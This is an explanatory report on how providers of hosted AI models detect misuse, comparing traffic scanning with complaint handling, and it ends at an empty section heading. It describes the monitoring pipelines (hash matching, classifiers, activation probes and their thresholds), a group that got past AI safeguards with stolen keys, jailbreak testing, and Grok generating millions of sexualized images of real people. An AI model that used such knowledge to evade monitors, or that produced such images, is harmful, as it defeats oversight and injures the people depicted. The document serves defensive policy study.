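# Catching misuse of hosted AI models: scanning customer traffic versus acting on complaints

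## How a provider of hosted models learns of misuse

A hosted model is an AI model that runs on the servers of its developer or a cloud company. People use it over the internet, through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets one piece of software send requests to another. Every prompt and answer passes through the provider's machines, so the provider can check how customers use the model and cut off accounts that break its rules. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can download them and run the model on their own hardware, where the developer can't see how it is used or cut off access.

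A provider can learn of misuse through proactive monitoring or through complaints. Proactive monitoring is automated scanning of customers' prompts, outputs and account behaviour for misuse that nobody has reported. Under complaint-driven enforcement, the provider investigates and acts only after a report from a victim, a user, a researcher, another company or an authority. A provider can do both, and the practical dispute is mostly about how much to scan. Scanning can find misuse that no outsider would notice, but it subjects many innocent customers to inspection and leads to false accusations against some of them. A provider that relies on complaints avoids inspecting most innocent customers, but it tends to learn of misuse after the damage is done, and only if somebody notices the damage and works out whom to tell.

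### Who sees the traffic

How much a provider can see depends on how the customer gets access. It sees the most in its own consumer app, such as ChatGPT, where it holds the account details, any payment record, the network addresses and, unless the user has deleted it, the conversation history. An analyst can use that history to compare an odd request with what the same person asked a month earlier.

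Direct API customers write their own software and send requests from it. The provider still receives the full text of each prompt and response, along with a key that identifies the account. But it has less context, because a prompt may come from an automated script working through ten thousand documents, with no surrounding conversation to show what the customer is trying to do. Some business customers also have a zero data retention (ZDR) contract, under which the provider does not keep prompts and responses after processing them. If a complaint about such a customer arrives a week later, the provider has no text to review.

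Many API customers are businesses that sell their own products, such as a tutoring app or a customer-service bot. All the users of a product may reach the model provider through a single account. Unless the business attaches an identifier for each user, the provider cannot tell whether fifty suspicious requests came from one person or fifty. The business can tell which user sent each request, but it sees only its own product, and a user it bans can sign up for a different product built on the same model.

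When a cloud company resells a model that another firm developed, the cloud company runs the servers, holds the contract and handles the traffic. Depending on the agreement, the developer may never receive the prompts. So although the developer knows the most about what the model can do, it may have the least information about how people use it. An app built on the cloud service adds another company to the chain. For example, a student's question can go from a homework app to a cloud company that licenses the model from its developer, and each of the three companies has different information about how the model is used.

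A victim of misuse usually sees only the result, such as a letter, a phone call or a picture, and cannot tell from it which company's model helped to make it.

### Three cases

Suppose a user asks a model for a polite letter from a bank's security team that tells the reader to move savings into a "safe" account. The text is close to what a real bank might send, so a provider that scans the request may have little reason to stop it. The harm becomes visible when a reader loses money. The reader notices, perhaps days later, and complains to the bank or the police, but is unlikely to complain to the AI provider because they have no way of knowing that an AI model wrote the letter.

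A sexual deepfake of a real person is easier to recognise when it is made. A user who uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks for a nude version makes the purpose clear. The colleague may never find out unless the picture circulates. If it does, she has good reason to complain, but most likely to the website that shows it.

In the last case, a user spends several evenings privately asking for help making a biological weapon. There is no victim yet, and if the help is useful, outsiders may not notice until after an attack. A worried relative might tip someone off earlier. Otherwise, the only evidence is in the user's own records and on the host's servers, so the host has no complaint to act on.

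### Police patrols and fire alarms

Legislatures have a similar problem, because they delegate work to agencies whose daily decisions they cannot follow, and they need to find out when an agency strays. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) named the two main ways of doing this. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of what agencies do, on its own initiative, to find and discourage violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, accuse it of straying and seek a remedy.

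The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a handbook for members of Congress and their staff, gives annual budget hearings as an example of a patrol. Subcommittees question agency heads every year, whether or not anyone has complained. Its example of an alarm dates from 2014, when CNN and an inspector general reported long waits for care at veterans' health facilities and the deaths of veterans on the waiting lists. Congress then investigated and passed a law.

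Legislators have good reasons to prefer alarms. Patrolling takes time that they could spend on other things, and *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) adds that it defeats much of the purpose of delegating the work. With an alarm, someone else does the looking. An agency that expects an alarm may also behave better in advance, so Congress can look idle without having given up control, as *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) explains in summarizing the 1984 argument. Responding to alarms also brings legislators more credit. *And Congress Shall Know the Truth* (Grossman and Simon, 2008) observes that members who oversee the intelligence agencies win public attention for correcting failures, while the public never hears about averted threats.

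The preference can change. Johnson's *Governing in the Absence of Angels* (2003) cites data from the political scientist Joel Aberbach suggesting that patrols later became the more common form of oversight, at least in the areas of domestic policy he studied. By then voters had lost faith in government, and members of Congress could claim credit for actively looking for problems.

All of this works only if someone outside the agency can see the harm and speak up. Intelligence work does not meet that condition. Journalists, academics and lobby groups watch most of what the federal government does, but Grossman and Simon point out that they cannot watch secret operations, so Congress has few outsiders to raise an alarm. The press needed a leak to expose the National Security Agency's warrantless monitoring of international calls and emails. A private conversation with a hosted model is closer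 to the intelligence case than to the veterans' hospitals. There may not even be anyone to leak it, because the user can be the only person who took part.

Lupia and McCubbins note that anyone with an opportunity to report also has an opportunity to lie, so the listener has to know something about the informant's motives. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, draws from their model three grounds for believing a report: the informant spent effort or money to make it, would be penalized for lying, or wants the same outcome as the listener. An anonymous web form that takes a minute to fill in gives an AI provider hardly any of these assurances. Making the form harder to use would screen out some false reports, but it would also turn away some real victims. Bawn treats the difficulty of sounding an alarm as a design choice that Congress can use to help particular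 groups be heard.

Even honest informants give a one-sided picture. Cameron and Gordon discuss the economist Canice Prendergast's analysis of agencies that provide services. Clients complain when an agency denies them a benefit but not when it grants one by mistake, just as students protest only grades that are too low. Users of a hosted model have the same incentives. They will appeal if the provider wrongly blocks them but not if they wrongly get help with a weapon, so a provider that listened only to its customers would hear far more about too much caution than about too little.

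The comparison with Congress doesn't hold for cost. Congress patrols by sampling because hearings and staff time are expensive. A provider can run software over all of its traffic, but much of the expense then comes from having people review what the software flags, and some innocent customers lose access during the review. In Lupia and McCubbins's model, the legislature doesn't have to choose between patrols and alarms and may use either, both or neither.

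### An early proposal for patrolling hosted AI

The idea of scanning customer traffic for misuse of hosted AI is older than ChatGPT. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020) proposed building on records that providers already had, since they charged by the request and so kept some record of each one. The typical product at the time was a ready-made model for recognising faces, translating text or transcribing speech. Customers could start using one with a few clicks and little or no contact with the provider, so the provider had few chances to ask what they wanted it for.

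Their design starts with the log of each transaction, which contains its metadata (such as the time, the client's network address and the size of the input), the request and the response. A provider could add by-products of the processing, such as the numerical encoding of a face, and profiles of how each customer normally behaves. Software would then check the data for "misuse indicators". For face recognition, a very high rate of requests, many faces in a single image or a steady flow of different faces might indicate surveillance of a whole population. Repeated searches for the same face might mean that a customer is tracking one person. A customer whose images keep containing both faces and placards might be screening protests.

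Such a list covers only misuse that someone has anticipated. To catch the rest, Javadi and colleagues suggested anomaly detection, a technique from network security that compares a customer's behaviour with that customer's own past and with the behaviour of other customers. This relies on most customers behaving properly. They also noted that some attacks, such as attempts to reconstruct a model's training data from its answers, might require coordinated use of several accounts, which a provider could miss if it checked each account separately. Searching across many requests, sessions or accounts was later called cross-session detection.

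Javadi and colleagues cautioned that an indicator is often only a sign of possible misuse. A photo-album service, for instance, would also send in many faces. Their paper is a proposal and reports no trial or error rates.

They listed reasons for a provider to monitor: its reputation, its terms of service, the value of the model itself, and the fact that it profits from selling powerful tools cheaply and at scale. Against that, customers might not accept being watched, especially where their work is commercially sensitive, and the law gave providers some reason to look away. European rules of the time shielded a passive host from liability for illegal material as long as it had no actual knowledge of it. It was uncertain whether AI providers qualified for the shield at all, but if they did, a provider that went looking might lose it, and so might prefer to "play dumb". (The EU's Digital Services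 Act of 2022 has since removed part of that incentive: a host that searches for illegal content voluntarily and in good faith does not lose its protection for that reason alone.)

Most of their indicators rely on counting, which works better for face recognition than for language models. A request for a scam letter resembles a request for a newsletter in size and timing but differs in wording. To catch the scam, a provider has to process what customers write, which intrudes more on their privacy. Large providers now routinely scan customer traffic, often with a classifier, a model that scores how likely a request, response or account is to break a given rule.

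### Four possible outcomes

A flag is a mark that a scan places on a request, conversation or account for further review. Scans can mistakenly flag legitimate use or fail to flag misuse.

| | Really misuse | Really innocent |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | Caught misuse | False accusation |
| **Not flagged** | Missed misuse | Innocent use left alone |

The base rate is the share of all accounts or requests that involve misuse. Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of misuse that a method catches. The false positive rate is the share of innocent accounts or requests that a method flags. Precision is the share of flagged accounts or requests that actually involve misuse.

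The false positive rate is the share of innocent customers that a scan flags. People often confuse it with the chance that a flagged customer is innocent, which depends heavily on the base rate of misuse. Where misuse is rare, a scan can flag very few of the innocent customers and still be wrong about most of the customers it flags, because innocent customers are so numerous. Bayes' rule gives the exact relation.

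The same table works for complaints, with "reported" in place of "flagged". Probably only a small share of innocent customers are ever reported. Recall depends on who can see the harm, so it should be higher for a deepfake in circulation than for a private request about weapons. Precision depends on how often complaints are mistaken or malicious.

Someone also has to decide what counts as misuse, and the text alone may not be enough to tell. A security trainer and a criminal can ask for the same phishing email in the same words.

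Missed misuse is the hardest outcome to count. A provider can review its flags and count how many were right, but it has no list of the cases it missed. Well-founded complaints about accounts that the scan passed over supply part of that list. Similarly, when a scan uncovers a fraud operation that nobody had reported, the provider learns something about how much complaints leave out.

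## How reports of misuse lead to action, and where they fail

A complaint leads to action only if the person reporting the misuse and the provider's staff each complete several steps. With the fake letter from a bank's security team, the reader has to realise that it is fake, work out that a model wrote it and which company runs that model, find where the company takes reports, and send something its staff can use. The staff then have to pick the report out of a queue, trace the letter to an account and decide what to do about the account. If anyone gives up or makes a mistake at any step, the fraudster keeps access.

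### Multiplying the steps

The recall of complaints, meaning the share of misuse that they catch, is the product of the chances of getting through each step:

Recall = P(someone notices) × P(they identify the provider) × P(they send a usable report) × P(the provider acts)

Each probability applies only to cases that got through the earlier steps. Sending a usable report includes finding the right channel. The last step covers all the provider's work: sorting reports, tracing the account and enforcing the rules. The figures below are guesses to illustrate the arithmetic.

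| Step | Hidden misuse | Visible misuse with an identifiable victim |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| They identify the provider | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| They send a usable report | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| The provider acts | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| **Recall** | **0.6%** | **about 29%** |

Out of 1,000 cases of hidden misuse, people notice 300, identify the provider in 60 and send a usable report in 12, and the provider acts on 6. When misuse is visible, each step succeeds at least half the time, but about 71% of cases still lead to no action.

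Recall can never be higher than the probability of the weakest step, so it matters a lot which step a provider improves. Hiring enough staff to act on every usable report of hidden misuse would only double recall, to 1.2%. For visible misuse, a better reporting form that raised the third step from 0.5 to 0.8 would lift recall to 46%. For the private request about a biological weapon, the first probability is close to zero, so recall would stay close to zero even with a better form or more staff.

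The provider has more than one opportunity to catch a fraudster who writes to hundreds of people. If each of n victims independently has a probability p of setting off a successful report, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 0.6% and 100 victims, this is about 45%. That estimate is probably much too high, because the victims aren't independent. They all received the same kind of letter, and nothing in it identifies the model, so whatever keeps one victim from reporting successfully will tend to stop the rest.

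### Where a report can go

Users can report content as illegal or against OpenAI's rules through a web form or through buttons in ChatGPT and the GPT Store, a directory of customised chatbots. According to its EU transparency report for 2024, OpenAI checks reported content against its own rules first, and considers the law only if the rules allow the content and the reporter alleges that it is illegal. Its responses range from disabling a shared link to closing the account.

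A report button next to an answer is useful to the person who asked the question. In deliberate misuse, though, that person is the offender, and the victim, such as the target of a scam, never sees the button. Report buttons are more useful on material that strangers can open, such as a shared conversation or a chatbot listed in a store.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets minimum standards for reporting. Under Article 16, a hosting service must give anyone an easy electronic way to report content they consider illegal. A proper notice explains why the content is illegal, gives its exact location, and normally includes the sender's name and email address. The host must confirm receipt, decide in good time, and tell the sender the result and how to contest it. EU law forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor, so the system relies heavily on these notices.

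Platforms often don't properly tell people who report content what they decided and how to challenge the decision. Article 16(5) of the EU's Digital Services Act requires them to do so. KPMG compared the 2024/2025 audit reports on large platforms and found that this requirement drew more negative opinions than any other provision. Auditors gave a negative opinion on it in 43% of the reports.

Article 16 suits public posts better than private conversations with a model. An outsider can't give the location of a chat that only the user can open, and a printed scam letter is no longer on the host's servers. OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* nonetheless points users to a form for Article 16 reports. Government authorities have a separate portal.

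Article 22 of the DSA creates "trusted flaggers", organisations with proven expertise whose notices online platforms must handle first. National regulators award the status and can withdraw it. This partly solves Bawn's problem of when to believe an informant, since a trusted flagger has worked for its status and would lose it by reporting carelessly. But the duty covers services that spread content to the public, so it does little to address misuse in private chats.

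Other companies, researchers and police also send tips, sometimes straight to a provider's investigators. They can bring evidence that no single victim has. For example, a bank might collect 500 copies of the same letter and notice that they share odd phrases.

Cloud companies that host models have their own abuse desks, which developed to handle illegal websites and attacks on computers. Google Cloud's form has fields for network addresses, web addresses and logs. The *Abuse reporting FAQs* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, tell people who report an attack to supply times, ports and log extracts, and people who report content to supply its web address. Someone who has received an AI-written letter has none of these details, unlike the operator of an attacked server.

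Microsoft's *What's new in the MSRC Report Abuse Portal and API* (2024) lists "Responsible AI" as a type of incident that people can report, but puts it under threats related to web addresses. Microsoft has two channels for reports about its hosted OpenAI models. Varshney (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's question site, told a user in June to send suspicions of abusive use to the abuse portal, and to email a different team about outputs that the filters should have stopped. Neither channel requires a subscription, but a victim first has to know that the model ran on Microsoft's cloud.

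Victims of ordinary phishing already struggle to get help by reporting it. *From Victims to Defenders* searched for official advice using 1,209 terms that a victim might use, and found that reporting to a government body may not solve the victim's problem, because such bodies don't act on individual cases.

### One test of an AI provider's form

*OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a September 2025 test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. Its researchers opened a ChatGPT account posing as "Mimi", a 13-year-old girl in Dublin, and held two conversations, one about self-harm and suicide and one about eating disorders. When the chatbot did not readily answer, they sometimes said the answer was for a presentation. They picked the 20 most harmful answers, reported each through OpenAI's web form the next day, and watched Mimi's inbox for two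 weeks.

OpenAI replied once, after seven days. Its message didn't indicate which of the 20 reports it was about, and offered no next steps.

One reply to 20 reports is a poor result for anyone who hopes to hear back, but the test measured only replies. OpenAI's staff may have read the other 19 reports, or even acted on them, without writing to Mimi. All 20 came from one new account on one day, so OpenAI may also have handled them as a single complaint, and 1 in 20 is a weak guide to how often it answers other people. More importantly, the reports were about the model's answers to Mimi, so OpenAI had no abusive customer to trace or ban, and the test can't be used to estimate a figure for the last step in the chain.

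### What hosting companies do with reports

Better evidence on that last step comes from web hosting, where companies have taken abuse reports by email for decades. In *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, Vasek and Moore (2012) used reports of malware-spreading websites that the public had sent to StopBadware, a non-profit, over two months in 2011. They sent detailed notices about some sites, brief notices about others and none about the rest. Within a day, 32% of sites with a detailed notice were clean, against 13% of those with no notice. After 16 days, the figures were 62% and 45%. Brief notices worked about as well as sending nothing, and a second notice from a different source didn't help.

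Whether a report has any effect can therefore depend on the evidence it contains. Nearly half of the sites in the comparison group became clean without a notice from the researchers, so crediting the notices with the full 62% would badly overstate their effect.

In *Understanding the Role of Sender Reputation in Abuse Reporting and Cleanup*, Cetin, Jhaveri and colleagues (2015) tested whether it matters who sends the report. They had a private list of websites that nobody else had reported and that were infected by the Asprox botnet, a network of hijacked computers. They randomly assigned 486 infected web addresses to a control group or to one of three senders: an individual with a Gmail address, Delft University of Technology, or StopBadware. Each sender emailed the same detailed message to the hosting company and the site's owner.

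| Cleaned after 16 days | First campaign | Second campaign |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 35% | 26% |
| Individual | 70% | 49% |
| University | 65% | 44% |
| StopBadware | 81% | 48% |

Reports helped in both campaigns. The differences between senders were not statistically significant, though in the first campaign each sender had only 17 to 23 sites, too few to rule out a moderate advantage for StopBadware. Cleanup rates fell in the second campaign, which Cetin and colleagues attributed to a change in the botnet that made infections harder for hosts to identify. An AI provider could have the same trouble with a complaint it can't check against its own records.

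Their trial also shows that replies are a poor guide to action. Of 480 messages, 11 got a reply from a person. Recipients who never answered had still cleaned 48% of their sites after 16 days, which is a reason to be careful about reading much into OpenAI's silence towards Mimi. Working addresses for site owners were also hard to find. Of the 240 messages sent to them, 173 bounced, compared with only one of those sent to hosting companies. Results varied widely between hosts. InMotion cleaned all of its infected sites on the list, while the French company OVH cleaned about a fifth of its own.

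Contacting a site's owner directly, where possible, seems to help. *Remedying Web Hijacking* covers 760,935 incidents that Google's systems identified in 2014 and 2015. Direct contact with owners raised the likelihood of cleanup by more than 50% and shortened infections by at least 62%. This wasn't a randomised trial, so some of the difference may come from more attentive owners being easier to reach.

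*Abuse Reporting and the Fight Against Cybercrime* (Jhaveri, Cetin and colleagues, 2017), a survey drawing on more than 50 studies, reports that an average-sized host can easily receive thousands of abuse reports a day. It also describes large gaps in what gets reported. One study of 25 commonly used blacklists of abusive sites and machines found that more than 99% of the entries appeared on only one list. Another estimated that 15 public malware blacklists together caught less than 20% of the sites they were meant to catch. Some of those lists rely on automatic detection, so the figures don't measure complaints alone, but they give little reason to think that outside observers see most abuse.

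Whether misuse gets reported also depends on who gains from reporting it. Jhaveri and colleagues cite research showing that banks worked hard to close phishing sites that used their own names, but did less about sites recruiting people to launder the stolen money. The recruitment sites also cost banks money, but the losses were spread across many banks and embarrassed no particular one. An AI-written scam that names no company may be neglected for the same reason.

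In *Behind the Curtain*, Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2025) interviewed 24 people at hosting companies and web agencies in eleven countries. Most of their employers routinely handled warnings about insecure websites, yet earlier studies found that only 20% to 30% of warnings lead to a fix. The hosts generally accepted responsibility for removing phishing pages and malware, but they saw the weak software that let attackers in as the customer's problem, and low hosting fees gave them little reason to do more. A cloud company that resells a model could similarly treat misuse by an app's users as the app maker's problem.

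The closest look at an abuse desk comes from records that Dutch investigators copied in a 2020 police raid on a hosting company with a long reputation for ignoring abuse. *Tickets to Hide* (Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2026) analysed the 1.3 million abuse reports in those records, which covered nine years. The company had notified the customer in 2.6% of cases. About three quarters of the reports were copyright complaints, which it almost always ignored. Excluding those, it had notified the customer in 9.7% of cases, and for reports of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) it had done so in 46%.

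The company's response depended heavily on who sent the report. It passed on 60% of the spam reports from Spamhaus, which publishes a widely used blocklist of network addresses that send spam. It had learned to take these reports seriously after Spamhaus once listed all of the company's addresses, which left thousands of people unable to send email. Netcraft, a firm that checks phishing pages carefully before reporting them, got a response to 72% of its phishing reports. Individuals who reported CSAM got almost no responses.

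This finding and the trial by Cetin and colleagues can both be right, though they seem to conflict. StopBadware had a good reputation but no power over the hosts it wrote to, while Spamhaus could hurt a host's business. The trial also covered many ordinary hosts, whereas Bijmans and colleagues studied a single notorious one, whose behavior is a poor guide to how a large AI company would act. If pressure matters most, a complaint from a regulator or a major customer will probably be more effective than the same complaint from a stranger.

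The 2.6% is a share of reports, and many reports were repeats. One automatic system sent the same report every 15 seconds, and in another case a single notice to a customer covered 1,575 spam reports. The company's record would look somewhat better if counted by incident. But a notice may change nothing. Bijmans and colleagues found only four customers the company had cut off over abuse, all for attacks that flooded other machines with traffic.

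Repeated reports can also annoy recipients who want them. In *Binge, Bot, Repeat* (2026), a study of video piracy on the messaging service Telegram, researchers reported 14,742 posts to 17 US production companies. Fourteen companies acknowledged the reports. Five asked for one batch a day instead of a separate message for each post, and four said the added context helped them decide what to deal with first. Even large firms with a duty to report can send too little information. According to *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024), only about half of the reports to the CyberTipline, the US clearing house for suspected child sexual exploitation, contain enough to act on.

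The big cloud companies now describe an orderly process for handling reports. AWS, for example, sends an automatic confirmation, reviews the report, notifies the customer and works with them to fix the problem. If that fails, it tries to shut off only the part of the service that hosts the abuse. It doesn't tell the reporter who the customer is.

Forwarding the complaint makes sense if the customer has been hacked or is careless, or if the customer is an app maker, since only the app maker can tell which of its users sent a request. But if the customer is the one misusing the model, forwarding the complaint alerts them, and they can open another account. An intermediary may not be much help either. One customer of the company that Bijmans and colleagues studied explained, "we are resellers, we can't control every client".

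### When the paying customer is the victim

An API key works much like a password. A thief who has one can send requests to a model in the customer's name and at the customer's expense.

In January 2025 a US court unsealed Microsoft's lawsuit against a group that Microsoft later named Storm-2139. In *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, Masada, a lawyer in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, accused the group of building tools to get past the safeguards of AI services, including Microsoft's. The group used customer credentials it had found exposed on public websites, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Sues Hacking Group Exploiting Azure AI for Harmful Content Creation* (2025). It then sold access to others. When Microsoft discovered the scheme, it cut off that access and strengthened its safeguards, according to SC Magazine UK.

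A customer whose key has been stolen can easily report the misuse, because it knows the provider, has an account number and can point to the charges. It can discover the theft from its invoice, much as victims of payment fraud do from a card statement, but whether it notices depends on how large the charges are relative to its usual spending. A firm that normally spends $300 a month will spot a charge of $20,000, but a firm that spends $2 million a month may not.

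Customers have a strong reason to check for misuse, because Google Cloud and its competitors don't automatically absorb the loss. Google holds customers liable for charges that result from resources they failed to secure. It also alerts customers when it detects that they may have accidentally published a key, and the alert can arrive well before the first unusual bill.

When a customer complains about a bill, the provider learns that someone has stolen the customer's key, but it has to look at the requests to find out what the thief was making. It also has to cancel the key without treating the customer as the culprit. A person who appears in a picture the thief made has an even harder time than usual finding out who made it, because tracing the picture to an account leads to an innocent company.

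### Grok and the limits of visible harm

In late 2025 and early 2026, many victims could see both the harm and its source. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posts answers publicly on X, the social network under the same ownership. On 29 December, X gave users a feature for altering photographs of real people, and users quickly began using it to undress the people in them. Bloomberg's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reported that this happened thousands of times an hour at its peak, to victims ranging from OnlyFans performers to a deputy prime minister.

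The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them sexualised women. CCDH used AI to help classify a sample of 20,000 images, and classed 12,995 (65%) as sexualised images of adults or children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the resulting estimate as about 3 million of all 4.6 million images, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. Both totals count sexualised images without separating out the people who objected, so they aren't counts of victims.

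Most of what was needed to act on reports was in place. The pictures were public and carried Grok's name, and the same company ran the model and the website. X's response in early January was aimed at individual users. It said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

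Handling that many cases one at a time would have been nearly impossible. The New York Times's lower estimate works out at 200,000 sexualised images a day. If people had reported every one and a reviewer had spent a minute on each, X would have needed more than 400 reviewers working eight-hour days, before acting against any accounts.

Changes to the product addressed the problem at its source. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, notes that the restrictions came only after widespread harm and public outcry. In a sense the complaints worked, because they were numerous and loud enough to force a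 change that also protected people who had never complained. But the first restriction took 11 days, and by then users had made millions of the images.

In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had still found explicit material on the platform. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) noted that a European Union ban on AI tools for undressing people began to apply in December, and asked whether Europe needed new rules or better enforcement of the old ones.

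Grok was unusual because all this happened in public. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examines a 4chan board where people ask others to make sexual images. It argues that earlier research overlooked the shift towards targets who aren't famous, partly because those images circulate less and attract little public attention. For a private person whose picture stays on such a board, the 0.9 chance of noticing in the visible case above is far too high.

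Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act of 2025 has required platforms that carry users' content to remove an intimate image, whether real or AI-made, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the rule.

The 48 hours start with the request, so the victim still has to find the picture first. The website only has to remove the image. It doesn't have to work out which model made it or tell that model's provider, and the person who made it can make another. Grok's provider and the website were under common ownership, but usually they are separate companies, so a successful removal may leave the abuser's AI account untouched. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, wants platforms to go further, and in September it warned companies that they had only weeks left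 to put in place measures to stop such images from spreading (Ofcom, 2026).

### Mistaken and malicious reports

Some reports are wrong. Jhaveri and colleagues mention a well-known embarrassment in which copyright enforcers sent takedown requests to network printers. Researchers at the University of Washington had provoked the requests in 2008 to show that anyone could make an innocent network address look like a file-sharer's.

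A customer's rival could forge a screenshot of a terrible answer from the customer's chatbot and send it to the model provider. If the provider has kept the conversation, it can check whether the answer is real. If the customer has a zero data retention contract, the provider can't check and has to decide whether to believe the reporter or the customer. A rival could also coax the chatbot into breaking the rules and then report the customer. The provider's records would confirm that the answer was genuine, and only a careful reading of the whole conversation would show who was to blame.

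The law gives hosts mixed incentives. Article 23 of the DSA requires online platforms to warn people who often send plainly unfounded notices, then suspend processing of their notices. The Take It Down Act protects a platform that removes a picture in good faith, even if the picture is lawful, and sets no penalty of its own for a false request. Because the Act also gives platforms only 48 hours to act on a request, it is safer for them to remove a picture before checking whether the request is sound.

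Cloud companies give accused customers a chance to respond. AWS's *Abuse notice FAQs* explain that the customer receives the report, can dispute it, and can ask for more time. AWS identifies the customer from clues such as which network address was active at the time of the abuse, and it invites customers to object if it has picked the wrong one. But AWS may suspend the account if the customer misses any deadline in the notice, so an innocent firm could lose its service because the message went to someone who had left. Google tells customers to make sure its compliance emails don't go to their spam folder.

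Acting on a correct report can also hurt innocent people. Jhaveri and colleagues quote a company as saying that 1.8 million of its customers were offline shortly after a 2014 takedown, in which Microsoft used a civil lawsuit to seize internet domains shared by criminals and ordinary customers. A provider that closes an app maker's account over one user's misuse also cuts off the app's other users, though on a smaller scale.

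### Harms that nobody built a classifier for

Defenders of complaints reasonably reply that a victim can report misuse that fits no existing category, while a classifier looks for kinds that somebody thought of in advance. OpenAI acknowledges in its transparency report that it can't predict every abusive use of its technology and relies partly on human investigators to look for new ones.

Older kinds of abuse offer some support. Artists Against 419 is a volunteer group that tracks the fake bank websites used in advance-fee fraud, where the victim pays a fee to release a fortune that doesn't exist. Jhaveri and colleagues explain that such groups formed around scams that hurt the public but that no established business had a direct financial reason to pursue. When Microsoft added malicious sign-in apps to its reporting portal in 2024, it cited customer feedback and trends among attackers, and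 said the new reports would improve its own detection of such apps.

Scanning can also find some unexpected misuse, for instance through the anomaly detection that Javadi and colleagues proposed. But a new kind of scam may look ordinary in a provider's records, and then the provider needs someone who lost money to explain what is wrong with it.

A single report can also help uncover other cases. If the provider acts on 6 of the 1,000 hidden cases, and each reveals a distinctive pattern that leads investigators to ten others, the total rises from 6 to 66 and recall from 0.6% to 6.6%. The provider finds the extra 60 by searching the traffic of customers nobody has reported.

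## How providers scan customer traffic

Scanning is a series of filters. The first checks need little enough computation to run on every request. Each later check takes more work and covers less of the traffic, until a person reads the few cases that remain. Microsoft publishes one of the fuller descriptions of such a system, for the models it hosts on its Azure cloud, including OpenAI's. Microsoft classifies content, looks for patterns of abuse, and reviews what it finds before deciding what to do about the customer. Other providers add checks before or after these steps.

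### Matching uploads against known images

The simplest check looks for pictures that someone has already identified as child sexual abuse material (CSAM). For each upload, software computes a hash, a short code derived from the picture, and compares it with the hashes in a database of known CSAM. These hashes usually change little when someone resizes a picture or saves it in another format, so ordinary copies still match. A person has normally reviewed the original before its hash enters the database, so a match is much stronger evidence than a classifier's score.

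The check finds only pictures already in the database. It can't recognise a new photograph, a picture a model has just generated or a written description of abuse. It also can't catch the deepfake of a colleague, because her original photograph is innocent. Coverage also depends on the product. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company matches uploaded images on its first-party products, which leaves out at least the Claude models that customers reach through another company's cloud.

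### Scoring prompts and answers

Classifiers can assess material that nobody has seen before. Microsoft's classifiers check the text and images in prompts and answers for set categories of harm and assign a severity level. Anthropic uses versions of its own Claude models as classifiers, some with special training and some with only written instructions. It can run several at once, each for one type of harm. Anthropic can stop an answer or add instructions that steer the model away from a harmful one.

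The request for a nude picture of a colleague should therefore score high, while the letter from a bank's security team may score low.

Results also depend on which text the classifier gets, because an answer can look harmless without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared two designs at Anthropic. The older one judged prompts and answers separately, while the newer "exchange" classifier judged each answer together with its prompt. Testers tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from models behind each design. They found serious weaknesses less than half as often with the exchange classifier, but it needed 50% more computing.

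Running a second language model over every request is expensive. It can double the cost if the second model is about as capable as the first, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, point out. Both Anthropic and Google have therefore developed activation probes. When a language model processes text, it computes activations, long lists of numbers that represent the text internally. A probe is a small classifier that reuses those numbers. The simplest kind multiplies each one by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

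P(harmful) = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number to a number between 0 and 1. The probe takes little extra computation because the model has already computed x. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations for each token (a word or piece of a word), while even a small separate model needs about 8 billion.

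In Anthropic's current design, a probe scores every exchange while the model is writing. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe 55% and the classifier 45%. The two work well together because they tend to make different mistakes. On jailbreak attempts (prompts that try to get past a model's safeguards), their scores agreed less than those of two separate classifiers did. OpenAI has also used two stages for biology, but its first stage only checks whether the conversation is about biology.

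### Account signals and patterns over time

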